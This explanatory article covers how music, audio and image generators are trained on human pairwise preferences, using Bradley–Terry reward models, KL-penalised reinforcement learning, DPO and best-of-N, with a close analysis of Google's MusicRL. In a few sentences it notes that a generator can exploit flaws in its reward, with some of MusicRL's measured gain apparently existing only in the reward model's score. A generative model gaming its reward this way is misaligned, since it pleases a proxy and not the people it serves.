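# Training music, audio and image generators on human preferences: judgements with several dimensions

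## How generative models are trained from human comparisons

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a generative model. The model has already learned to imitate a large collection of recordings or pictures, and now learns from people's judgements of generated outputs. Usually, a person hears or sees two outputs for the same text prompt and picks the better one. The record of that choice is called a pairwise comparison. Chatbot developers made the method standard, and developers of music, sound, speech and image generators have since adopted it.

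A listener choosing between two pieces of music weighs several things at once. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin et al., 2024), which describes a Google DeepMind music generator tuned on listeners' choices, names three qualities that a clip should have: text adherence (fit to the prompt), acoustic quality (freedom from artefacts) and musicality (general pleasantness). Suppose the prompt is "upbeat workout music", which could mean a retro guitar solo or a technopop beat. One clip is a spotless recording of a slow, pretty piano piece, and the other is a driving electronic track with an audible hiss. The piano piece has better acoustic quality, the electronic track fits the prompt better, and their musicality depends on the listener. If the listener picks the electronic track, the record contains only that choice, without the reason for it.

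### How the generators work

A second of digital sound contains tens of thousands of numbers, so most music generators work on a compressed version, which a separate decoder turns back into sound. Many image generators do the same with pixels.

Token-based generators write the compressed version as a sequence of symbols, called tokens. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) gives the figures for MusicGen, an open music model. Its compression scheme describes each second of audio with 50 frames of four tokens, each from a table of 2,048, so a 30-second clip takes 6,000 tokens. Much as a chatbot generates words, the model uses the prompt and the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, draws one, and repeats. (MusicGen saves time by drawing up to four staggered tokens per step.) The probability of the whole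 clip is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens drawn.

To train a diffusion generator, the developer mixes random noise into real clips or images, and the network learns to predict that noise. The training loss is the squared error of the prediction. To generate a clip or image, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps. Each step revises the whole clip or image, whereas a token model produces it one token at a time from start to finish.

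Flow-matching generators also turn noise into data, but their network learns a velocity. If one number in the compressed clip has a true value of 3 and starts from a random noise value of −1, the straight path from noise to data is 4 units long. The target velocity is 4 along the whole path, and the value is 0 a quarter of the way along. Many such paths cross in training, and the network learns an average velocity at each point. This averaging can bend the route, so the sampler follows it in short steps.

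All these training losses measure resemblance to the data. Cideron and colleagues point out that next-token prediction carries no prior knowledge of musicality. Image models have the same problem. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, observe that nobody can carefully curate a training set on the scale of the internet, so a model that imitates it departs from what most people prefer in beauty and in following instructions. Herremans and Roy (2025), in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*, argue that such training captures surface patterns and misses what makes music pleasing. That seems too strong, since a model that imitates good music well must learn a good deal of what makes it good. But imitation lacks a ranking of the examples, so a recording with hiss counts in the loss exactly as a clean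 one does.

Some developers filter the training data with learned predictors of recording quality, but filtering still requires some measure of what people like. Even a perfect dataset contains only examples to copy. A generator's typical errors are not among them, so the model can't learn from the data which of its outputs people would reject.

### Ratings and comparisons

The obvious way to collect judgements is a mean opinion score test, in which several people rate each output, usually from 1 to 5, and the researcher averages the ratings. But listeners tend to spread their ratings across the scale even when the outputs are close in quality, so a system's score depends on which others are in the test. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started from an existing test of 187 speech systems and re-tested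 progressively smaller groups of the best, down to the top 11. In the original test, no sample from those 11 had received a 1. When listeners heard only the 11, they gave many 1s, and the weakest system's score fell by 1.28 points, although the recordings were the same. Cooper and Yamagishi also note that the published naturalness score of one speech system, Tacotron 2, went from 4.53 in 2018 to 3.01 in a 2022 study, though the two tests differed in too many ways for a direct comparison. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) tells reviewers not to compare mean opinion scores from separate listening tests.

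People also use rating scales differently, as Webb and Picinali (2025) stress in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*. Each person's use of the scale also drifts within a session, which *SAM Audio* (2025) gives as one reason for preferring paired tests. Comparisons avoid much of this, because two listeners who would rate the same clip 3 and 4 can each say which of two clips they would rather hear without having to share a scale. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, consider this especially valuable in music, where individual taste makes ratings drift most.

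In preference training, a model learns from human comparisons of some pairs of clips and then scores clips that no one has compared. This saves people from comparing every clip with every other, which would take n(n − 1)/2 judgements for n clips, or 496 for 32 clips.

A more serious problem is that a comparison doesn't record how strong the preference is, so a narrow win counts the same as a vast one. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that uses only such choices can always find the model its developer would most prefer. Suppose one language model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while a rival has slightly nicer style on two others. The rival wins two comparisons to one but is plainly the worse model. The proof concerns chatbots, but the same reasoning applies to music, where a model that stops ignoring the requested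 genre on one prompt can lose to a model that removes a faint click on two others. Some paired listening tests also ask how strong the preference is, and Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay for the improvement, but most preference datasets record only the winner.

### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has one score, s, and that the difference between two scores fixes the chance that one output beats the other:

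P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the two scores are equal, the chance that the electronic track is preferred is 50%. If it scores 0.4 more than the piano piece, e^(−0.4) is about 0.67, so the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.67), or about 60%. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 1.4 and 1.0 give the same result as 0.4 and 0.

Leaderboards also use Elo scores, borrowed from chess, which express the same relation on a different scale. A gap of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. One unit of Bradley–Terry score therefore equals 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 174 Elo points.

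| Score margin | Elo gap | Chance that the higher-scored output wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 69 | 60% |
| 1 | 174 | 73% |
| 2 | 347 | 88% |

A leaderboard usually gives each system one score across many prompts, while preference training requires a score for each clip. Comparing either kind of score with a published win rate requires knowing how ties were counted. A system with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 62.5% if ties are left out, and 60% if each tie counts as half a win.

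The Bradley–Terry formula is an assumption about how people choose. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the margins add up to 0.8, which implies that A beats C 69% of the time. Listeners may not choose this way if they attend to hiss in one pair and to the prompt in the next. Whitfill and Slocum also object to the idea that the margin measures how much better one output is. An answer that avoids an obvious spelling mistake and one that avoids dangerous medical advice may both win nearly every time. Bradley–Terry then gives them the same large margin, because the margin measures how reliably people choose an output, not how much they care about the difference.

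A reward model puts the formula to work. It is a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single score. Kim and colleagues, for instance, feed the clip and the prompt through existing audio and text networks, which they leave unchanged, and train only a small network on top, with about 2.8 million adjustable parameters. For each pair in the data the model scores both outputs, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice the person made:

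loss = −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser))

Suppose the electronic track's current score is 0.4 higher than the piano piece's. The loss is −log 0.60, about 0.51, if the listener chose the electronic track, and −log 0.40, about 0.91, if the listener chose the piano piece. Training then shifts the margin towards the listener's choice, in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the other piece. That probability is 0.40 if the listener chose the electronic track and 0.60 if the listener chose the piano piece. If 100 people heard this pair and 60 picked the electronic track, the shifts would balance at a margin of log(60/40), which is 0.405. For a tie, Kim and colleagues set the target probability to one half, which pulls the two scores together.

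Real datasets typically hold one vote per pair, which is too few to show how often listeners prefer one clip to the other. Training still works because the network scores every clip with the same parameters, so thousands of single votes on similar pairs together roughly approximate that frequency. This pooling also determines how the three musical qualities combine. The loss doesn't include listeners' reasons for their votes, so the final score weights acoustic quality against musicality in whatever way best predicts the winners across the whole dataset.

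The scores have no fixed zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to every score for one prompt leaves all the predicted choices for that prompt unchanged. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself. If people only compare clips made for the same prompt, the data also don't determine how a workout track should score against a lullaby made for another prompt.

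### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Once a developer has a reward model, they can train the generator by trial and error, using prompts but no recordings. The generator makes a clip from a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the generator's parameters are updated to make high-scoring clips more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In a token model, each token counts as an action. Cideron and colleagues compare the reward with a running estimate of the generator's current reward, and raise or lower the probabilities of the chosen tokens according to the difference.

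Left alone, this procedure would chase the score wherever it led. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

average reward − β × KL(tuned model, starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each output sampled from the tuned model, we divide the probability the tuned model gives it by the probability the starting model gives it, then average the logarithms of these ratios. A clip that has become twenty times as likely contributes log 20, about 3, which at β = 0.1 subtracts 0.3 points from the reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it learned from, so the generator should stay near them. The penalty also preserves variety, because a generator trained only to maximise reward could end up producing the same high-scoring output over and over.

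A weak penalty (a small β) can turn a mild majority preference into nearly uniform output. The objective has an exact solution, in which the ideal tuned model multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the starting model makes the piano piece and the electronic track equally often, and the electronic track has a reward 0.4 higher. With β = 1, the tuned model makes them in the ratio 40 to 60, matching how listeners divide. With β = 0.1 and the same listeners, the difference in exponents becomes 4, the odds become 55 to 1, and the electronic track accounts for 98% of the two.

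Reinforcement learning depends on trying different actions, so diffusion and flow models need to be adapted for it. A diffusion sampler can draw fresh noise at each step, so every denoising step can serve as an action, but a flow sampler follows a fixed route once the initial noise is chosen. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) replaces the flow sampler's deterministic equation with a random one that has the same distribution of intermediate results at each moment, then compares the rewards of several outputs for the same prompt. The KL penalty can also be applied at each denoising step. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) uses it to measure how far the tuned model's next move departs from the starting model's.

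This approach takes a lot of computation. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists three drawbacks: each update needs freshly generated samples, the developer must run several large models at once, and the generator can exploit flaws in the reward, which is only a stand-in for human preference.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution above and turned it around. If the ideal model p multiplies the starting model's probabilities p₀ by e^(r/β), then the reward must be recoverable from the two models:

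r(x) = β log [p(x) / p₀(x)] + β log Z

Z is the rescaling constant, a sum over every possible output and far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels. Putting that difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss on the generator itself:

loss = −log σ( β log [p(winner) / p₀(winner)] − β log [p(loser) / p₀(loser)] )

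At the start of training, p and p₀ are the same, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Training then raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and adjusts the model most for pairs that it currently ranks the wrong way round. For the margin to reach 0.4 at β = 0.1, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's must grow 55-fold. Over a clip of 6,000 tokens, this happens if the probability of each of the winner's tokens rises by less than 0.1% on average.

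The textbook presents DPO as the simpler and more stable method, but Jiang and colleagues report a general view that it is less robust than reinforcement learning and prone to overfitting. Both judgements can be right, because DPO's optimisation is ordinary supervised training, but in its basic form it uses a fixed set of pairs and never tests what the generator produces as it changes. If the pairs came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues advise first training the starting model on the winning outputs, to reduce the mismatch between the two models.

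The probabilities in the loss are simple products for a token model, but they are impractical to compute for a diffusion model, as *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) explains. Many denoising paths end in the same picture or clip, and its probability is a sum over all of them. Diffusion-DPO, the adaptation by Wallace and colleagues on which most later work builds, avoids this sum in several steps. It first applies the DPO loss to whole denoising paths instead of finished outputs. It then uses Jensen's inequality to replace the loss on a whole path with an average of losses on single steps. This average is never smaller than the original loss, so lowering it also limits the original. Sampling the model's own path backwards from a given output is intractable too, so Wallace and colleagues use the ordinary noising process instead, as the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes.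 Finally, they replace the probability of each step with the model's error in predicting the noise, which every diffusion model can compute.

In practice, the developer adds noise to the winner and the loser at a randomly chosen level, and both the tuned model and a frozen copy of the starting model predict that noise. Suppose the frozen copy has an error of 0.50 on each, while the tuned model has an error of 0.45 on the winner and 0.52 on the loser. The tuned model's error is 0.05 lower on the winner and 0.02 higher on the loser. Both changes are in the intended direction, so they add up to 0.07. Multiplying this total by a scaling factor that contains β gives the margin. With a factor of 10, the margin is 0.7 and the implied chance that the winner wins is 67%. For flow models, *TangoFlux* (2024), which describes a generator of sound effects and other audio, replaces the error in predicted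 noise with the error in predicted velocity.

The loss therefore measures preference by the relative ease of denoising, estimated at one random noise level at a time. Like the original loss, it depends only on the gap between winner and loser, so the model can lower it while getting worse at both, as long as it gets worse at the loser faster. To prevent this, *TangoFlux* adds the ordinary flow-matching loss on the winning clip, so that the model must keep reproducing the winner well.

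### Best-of-N selection

The simplest use of a reward model involves no further training of the generator. For each prompt the generator makes N outputs, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) calculate the limits of best-of-N selection. The selected output beats a single ordinary output at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 80% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 16. This is because the ordinary output and the N candidates are all equally likely to be the best, so the ordinary one is best once in N + 1 times. The KL divergence from the starting model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 0.64 for N = 4 and 1.8 for N = 16. This bound grows slowly, while the computation needed to generate the candidates grows in proportion to N.

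Selection uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every reward changes nothing, whereas in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as halving β. Selection also cannot produce anything that the generator would not have made unaided. If the model never makes a workout track without hiss, sixteen attempts will not contain one. Wins in those percentages are determined by the reward model's own score. If that model has learned to favour energetic rhythms, a listener who cares most about the hiss may well prefer one of the fifteen discarded clips.

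## MusicRL: 300,000 listener choices used to train a music model

The first large test of these methods on music used MusicLM, a generator that Google announced in January 2023. That May, Google opened it to the public through AI Test Kitchen, its site and app for experimental models. As Yim and Manickavasagam (2023) explained in *Turn ideas into music with MusicLM*, a user typed a prompt such as "soulful jazz for a dinner party" and got two versions of the track. The user could then give a trophy to the better one, and Google would use the trophies to improve the model.

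### The votes

Each clip lasted 20 seconds, and the trophy was optional. The interface gave no guidance on what to value, because Cideron and colleagues wanted each user's overall taste and instructions might have steered users towards particular attributes. They kept only the votes of users who had listened to both clips, which left 300,000 pairs, and set aside 15,000 of these for testing.

MusicRL used judgements from users rather than paid raters for several reasons. Raters often live in different countries from the people who use the product, and musical taste varies with culture. Raters also work for money and need instructions, whereas users want the music. The cost of paid judgements usually keeps such datasets below 100,000 comparisons. Herremans and Roy describe MusicRL's dataset as the largest known collection of human preferences for music generation. It is private, so outsiders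 can't rerun the analyses. The four open collections that Kim and colleagues pooled for their reward model all appeared in 2025.

9to5Google (2023) reported that the tool would reject some prompts that named artists or included vocals, so singing is probably rarer in the votes than in the music people wanted to hear.

### Three rewards

Cideron and colleagues built one reward for text adherence, one for acoustic quality and one for users' choices.

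The text reward comes from MuLan, an existing network trained on music clips and loosely matching descriptions. MuLan turns a prompt and a clip into vectors (lists of numbers) that point in similar directions when the clip fits the prompt. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which runs from −1 to 1. MuLan was trained on 10-second clips and the tuned models make 30-second ones, so the reward is the average over three segments.

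Cideron and colleagues trained a network to predict mean opinion scores for acoustic quality. They used 5,000 clips, some made by people and some by MusicLM, each rated by three people. The raters were told to judge only acoustic quality, so a dull tune in a clean recording should score well.

The third reward comes from a reward model trained to predict users' choices. A network that started from random parameters did no better than chance, so the team started from MusicLM's parameters, which already encoded a good deal about music. After 10,000 steps of 32 pairs each, slightly more than one pass through the 285,000 training votes, the model correctly predicted 60% of the held-out votes.

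### The training runs

MusicLM originally generated music in three stages. The first model produced "semantic" tokens, which keep a piece coherent over time. The second produced coarse acoustic tokens, and the third filled in the fine detail. For reinforcement learning, the team merged the first two stages into a single model that alternates between semantic and coarse acoustic tokens, so that one training run could improve both. The users had voted on clips from a different version of MusicLM.

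Most of the training prompts were sentences that LaMDA, a Google language model, had written about 150,000 popular songs, about four million in all. The team added captions and tags from a public music dataset and the users' own 300,000 prompts. For each generated clip, the objective to maximise was:

(1 − α) × Σ log p(token) × (reward − expected reward) − α × KL(tuned model, starting model)

The sum is over the clip's tokens. A second network estimates the expected reward from the tokens so far. Suppose its estimate is 0.7 halfway through a clip and the finished clip's reward is 0.9. Training then makes the next token more likely, in proportion to the difference of 0.2. If the reward is 0.5 instead, training makes that token less likely, again in proportion to 0.2. The reward is for the whole clip, so training also makes a weak bar in a good clip more likely, and only averaging over many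 clips corrects this.

Cideron and colleagues set α, the strength of the KL penalty, to 0.001, which is very weak. Even at a divergence of 60, the top of the scale on their plots, the penalty is 0.06 points, while training on the user reward raised that reward by 3 points. The main restraint was stopping early. The team saved copies of each model during training and picked the best by checking the scores and listening to the music.

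| Model | Reward | Starting point | Steps at the chosen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicRL-R | Text adherence and acoustic quality | MusicLM | 10,000 |
| MusicRL-U | User choices | MusicLM | 2,000 |
| MusicRL-RU | User choices | MusicRL-R | 1,000 |

For MusicRL-R, the team rescaled the quality score to between 0 and 1, because the two rewards worked best together when they were on the same scale. For MusicRL-RU, the KL penalty measured the distance from MusicRL-R instead of from MusicLM.

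The team also tried training on all three rewards at once and found that training in stages worked better, though they give no figures for the comparison. They hypothesise that this is because the rewards take different lengths of time to optimise, which is plausible. Training on the user reward over-trained the model in fewer than 2,000 steps, while the other two rewards took around 10,000 steps to optimise. A joint run therefore has to stop before text adherence and quality have improved much, or continue and over-train on the user reward. Giving the user reward a smaller weight might also have evened out the pace, but they report no test of this.

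The automatic scores moved as follows:

| Training reward | Predicted acoustic quality (1 to 5) | Text–audio similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None (MusicLM) | 3.5 | 0.58 |
| Acoustic quality only | 4.6 | 0.61 |
| Text adherence only | 4.1 | 0.71 |
| Both (MusicRL-R) | 4.4 | 0.71 |
| User choices (MusicRL-U) | 4.0 | 0.55 |

Cideron and colleagues conclude from the last row that user feedback particularly improves audio quality and hardly affects text adherence. The other rows weaken the claim about audio quality. Training on text adherence alone raised predicted quality to 4.1, slightly more than training on the users' choices did, although the text reward includes no judgement of sound quality. Perhaps MuLan, which learned from existing music, gives cleaner clips a higher similarity score. Or reinforcement learning of any kind may make the model's sampling less random, and its sound cleaner as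 a result. The team sampled every model at the same randomness setting, which they had chosen by ear to suit MusicLM. Running MusicLM itself at a lower setting would have helped to separate these explanations.

### What the raters preferred

For the human evaluation, the team wrote or gathered 101 prompts across a balanced range of genres, from "a gregorian chant" to "grunge with a drum n bass beat". They chose raters who had more than six years' experience of listening to varied styles and were fluent in written English. Each rater heard two clips, made by different models for the same prompt, and gave each a single rating from 1 to 5 based on how closely it matched the prompt, its acoustic quality and its overall appeal. The model with the higher rating won. Three raters judged each pair of clips, giving 303 results for every pair of models.

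MusicRL-R won 65% of these comparisons against MusicLM, tied 22.1% and lost 12.9%. Its win rate is 83% excluding ties, as with all win rates here, or 76% if each tie counts as half a win.

| Model | Mean opinion score | Wins (out of 909) | Win rate against MusicLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicLM | 3.07 | 133 | – |
| MusicRL-R | 3.54 | 362 | 83% |
| MusicRL-U | 3.54 | 372 | 74% |
| MusicRL-RU | 3.82 | 460 | 87% |

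The figure of 909 comes from comparing each model with the three others. MusicRL-RU also beat MusicRL-R 66% of the time and MusicRL-U 62% of the time. All these differences were statistically significant. More training on the same rewards probably wouldn't have made MusicRL-R or MusicRL-U as good as MusicRL-RU, because the team had stopped training both at what they judged to be their best points. The users' votes seem to have added something that the other two rewards lacked, and vice versa.

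Training on the 300,000 votes alone, though, did no better than training on the two narrower rewards. MusicRL-U and MusicRL-R have the same mean opinion score, and MusicRL-R needed only an existing text–audio network and ratings of 5,000 clips. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) reports a similar result for a later music generator trained by direct preference optimisation. On automatic measures, training on 32,000 pairs judged by people did no better than training on pairs ranked by several reward models.

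The win rates are not entirely consistent. If one Bradley–Terry score per model explained all the results, MusicRL-R would beat MusicRL-U about 63% of the time, because it won more often against MusicLM. But raters found the two comparable, and MusicRL-U did slightly better than MusicRL-R against MusicRL-RU. Chance may explain much of this, since each win rate comes from 101 pairs of clips. The same pattern would also appear if the two models had improved in different qualities and raters weighted those qualities differently in different comparisons.

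Cideron and colleagues list among their limitations that users supplied the votes while selected raters judged the results. The evaluation therefore doesn't measure how much the users themselves would have noticed or liked the change. Unlike the users, the raters were also given instructions, and these named text adherence and acoustic quality, the two qualities MusicRL-R had trained on, which may have favoured that model. In one respect the evaluation was a harder test for MusicRL-U, because its 74% came from people who had not supplied the votes, so the votes must reflect some tastes that the two groups share. About a third of the test prompts ask for singing or rapping, which the public tool had partly blocked.

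### What the votes recorded

To find out what users had attended to, the team compared several ways of predicting the 15,000 held-out votes.

| Way of predicting the winner | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reward model with the prompt and the full clip | 60% |
| Reward model without the prompt | About the same |
| Reward model with 3 to 5 seconds of audio | 56% |
| The clip with higher predicted acoustic quality | 53.3% |
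| The clip with higher text–audio similarity | 51.6% |

With 15,000 votes the sampling error is under one percentage point, so even 51.6% is better than guessing, though barely.

Cideron and colleagues argue that musicality influenced users' choices, because the other two qualities they considered, text adherence and acoustic quality, don't fully explain the results. By their reasoning, text adherence was not a main reason for the choices, since removing the prompt made little difference and text–audio similarity hardly predicted what users chose. Acoustic quality stays fairly constant through a clip, so a few seconds should be enough to judge it. But shorter excerpts lowered accuracy, so users must also have responded to something that takes longer to hear, which the team takes to be musicality. The paper's introduction goes further and states that the tests show user preferences to "strongly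 correlate with musicality".

The experiment didn't measure musicality, so it couldn't test whether musicality correlated with the preferences. The conclusion rests on elimination, which requires good measurements of the other two qualities and a complete list of candidates. MuLan's similarity score and the quality predictor are both imperfect, and any preference they fail to explain is attributed to musicality. If a clip has the wrong tempo and MuLan's score doesn't reflect it, a vote against that clip looks like a vote on musicality. A taste for loud or busy clips would also count as musicality, although few people would call it that.

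The test with shorter excerpts has a further problem. A five-second excerpt may leave out an acoustic fault, such as a click or a dropout 14 seconds into the clip, while three seconds are enough to hear musical features such as the instruments and often the rhythm. The reward model's accuracy was ten points above the 50% that guessing would give, and it kept six of those points with the short excerpts. Most of what it could predict was therefore audible within a few seconds.

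The largest difficulty is that both clips in a pair came from the same generator and the same prompt, so they often had similar sound quality and fitted the prompt about equally well. If both clips for "upbeat workout music" are driving electronic tracks with the same audible hiss, a listener who hates hiss has to choose for some other reason. The quality predictor can't predict that choice, however much the listener cares about quality. Its 53.3% therefore reflects how much the two clips differed as well as what users valued.

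Later data support this reading. *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic scores on 1,340 votes from Music Arena, a public site where visitors compare clips from different music generators. An existing predictor of production quality picked the winner 67.5% of the time, compared with 53.3% in MusicRL. The comparison is inexact because the predictor and the voters were different, but we would expect a higher figure if rival systems differ more in sound quality than two clips from one system do.

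Ma and colleagues also came closer to measuring musicality. Their annotators judged it separately from adherence to the prompt, and a reward model learned to predict both. When the researchers used its two scores to predict the Music Arena votes, musicality received a weight of 1.23 and text adherence 0.20. This supports the guess in MusicRL. But text adherence alone still predicted 69.7% of the votes, against 73.4% for musicality alone, so the two scores overlap heavily and the weights are an imprecise guide to how much each one matters.

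The annotators' idea of musicality also depended on the prompt, which could include lyrics and a reference recording. A reward model given the prompt matched 75.6% of their musicality choices, compared with 70.2% for a version without it. Ma and colleagues suggest that someone who asks for a "lo-fi aesthetic" may hear rough sound as a musical choice instead of a fault. If so, musicality partly depends on text adherence and acoustic quality, and subtracting them will not isolate it. MusicRL's tests still show that the votes contained information that its two automatic measures missed, and it is reasonable to guess that this information concerned musicality.

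### From 60% accuracy to a 74% win rate

Raters preferred MusicRL-U to MusicLM 74% of the time, even though the reward model used in training predicted only 60% of individual votes correctly. Those votes were between two clips from the same generator, whereas the 74% comes from comparing clips from two generators after training had made them differ.

Many of the reward model's errors were unavoidable. Members of the team judged 156 of the users' pairs and chose the same clip as the user 60% of the time, as often as the reward model did. With so few pairs, the true figure could be between about 52% and 68%. If listeners split 60 to 40 on a typical pair, a reward model that always predicts the majority's choice will still mispredict 40% of individual votes.

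Accuracy also depends on how close the choices are. Ma and colleagues asked their annotators how strongly they preferred the winner, and their reward model matched 67% of the weakest preferences and 82% of the strongest. According to *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026), Kim and colleagues' reward model reached 70.3% accuracy after training on only about 22,000 pairs, but many of its pairs came from different generators.

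Small preferences can add up, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that listeners choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and that the scores of MusicLM's clips for a prompt form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.35. Two random clips then differ by about 0.4 on average, so even a reward model that gave every clip its true score would predict only about 60% of the votes. But if training raises the average score by 1.1, slightly more than three standard deviations, the tuned model's clips beat MusicLM's 74% of the time. In theory, a shift of this size needs a KL divergence of only about 5, a small part of the range that Cideron and colleagues plot. An actual reward model estimates the scores less accurately, so training has to move the generator further for the same gain.

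In the experiment, the average user reward rose from −1.5 to more than 1.5. Taken at face value, a gap of 3 means the tuned model should win 95% of the time. Raters preferred it 74% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.05, roughly a third as large. Some of the shortfall may come from differences between users and raters, but some of the gain probably existed only in the reward model's score.

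The kind of error matters as well as the number. If the reward model scores some clips slightly too high and others slightly too low, for no consistent reason, the errors largely cancel over thousands of clips, leaving whatever tendency the votes had in common. An error that is always in the same direction doesn't cancel, so the generator learns it too.

Experiments with language models also show that a reward model's accuracy only loosely predicts how well training works. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports successfully training a chatbot with a reward model that was about 65% accurate. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), reward models trained on human labels predicted human choices better than those trained on an AI's labels (79.3% against 74.2% for summaries), but the language models tuned with the AI's labels did about as well on two tasks and better on a third. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024)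 found that moderately accurate reward models produced the best language models.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a partial explanation. A reward model's accuracy depends only on whether it ranks outputs correctly, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, since each update is proportional to the difference between the reward and its expected value. Suppose a reward model ranks every clip correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the clips the generator commonly makes, and a very low score to a few it almost never makes. Its accuracy is perfect, yet the generator has almost nothing to learn from. Razin and colleagues prove that such a reward model can train a generator arbitrarily slowly compared with a much less accurate one whose scores are more spread out. Their experiments, on language models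 with up to 8 billion parameters, agree with this.

The reward model's accuracy still matters, because a generator can improve only in ways that its reward model detects. MusicRL's reward model predicted votes equally well without the prompt, so it had little basis for rewarding a clip that fitted the prompt. Consistent with this, text–audio similarity slipped from 0.58 to 0.55 in MusicRL-U, and it fell drastically when the team continued training on the user reward.

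## When a single score can represent several qualities

MusicRL's user reward gave each clip one number, although the users who voted had several things to listen for. The simplest account of how a listener turns several qualities into one judgement is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × acoustic quality + w₂ × text adherence + w₃ × musicality

In the earlier "upbeat workout music" example, suppose the piano piece rates 5 for acoustic quality, 1 for text adherence and 3 for musicality, and the hissing electronic track rates 2, 5 and 3. A listener who weights these qualities at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 scores the piano piece at 2.2 and the electronic track at 4.0, and so prefers the electronic track.

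### Three meanings of "multi-dimensional"

People call preferences multi-dimensional because outputs have several qualities, because one person weights those qualities differently from prompt to prompt, or because people differ in how they weight them.

A single score can represent several qualities as long as their weights stay fixed. The weighted sum is then one number, which a reward model can learn from people's choices without separating the qualities.

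When the weights given to different qualities change with the prompt, a single score has to depend on the prompt as well as the clip. The same hiss may lower a workout track's score but not a lo-fi track's. Reward models normally take both prompt and clip as input, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, accordingly give each output one score for each prompt. *Ratio-scaling of listener preference of multichannel reproduced sound* (2005) describes a similar case, in which forty listeners compared music in eight playback formats, from mono to multichannel. Their preferences changed with the type of music, yet the Bradley–Terry model predicted their choices well. The reward model has to use the prompt, though, and MusicRL's seems to have barely done so.

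Differences between people are harder to represent with a single score. A second listener, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, scores the piano piece at 3.8 and the electronic track at 2.8. No single score can match both listeners' preferences. It can still match the overall split, since a margin of 0.4 correctly predicts that 60% of listeners will choose the electronic track. With three or more clips, it can fail to match the overall split too. The same problem arises when one person's weights change from pair to pair while the prompt stays the same.

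### Four premises

The case for training on a single score needs four premises:

1. Each person can rank any two outputs for the same prompt.
2. Each person's rankings are consistent, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. People share one ranking, apart from noise.
4. Votes reveal that ranking.

A listener might reject the first premise by saying that a spotless piano piece and a hissing dance track cannot be ranked against each other, which is different from being equally good. Removing a little of the hiss would tip the choice if the two were equally good, but might not if they are incomparable. Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, fitted a model that allows incomparable pairs to data from an older experiment, in which 46 listeners each compared 30 pairs drawn from 12 synthetic sounds. On a measure of predictive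 fit where lower is better, the model scored 1,594, against 2,047 for the better of two models that put all the sounds in order. For several groups of listeners, a few sounds were clearly inferior and a broad top layer had no order within it.

Listeners can be made to choose between two clips even when the clips are incomparable, and training uses only their choices. If the votes split evenly, equal scores describe them correctly. But an even split can also come from indifference or strong disagreement, and forced choices don't show which. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) therefore gives listeners a "no preference" option and measures how many express a preference and which way those preferences lean. Suppose 100 listeners split 50 to 50 on one pair, while on another 80 have no preference and the rest split 10 to 10. The lean is zero for both pairs, but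 the share with a preference is 100% for the first and 20% for the second.

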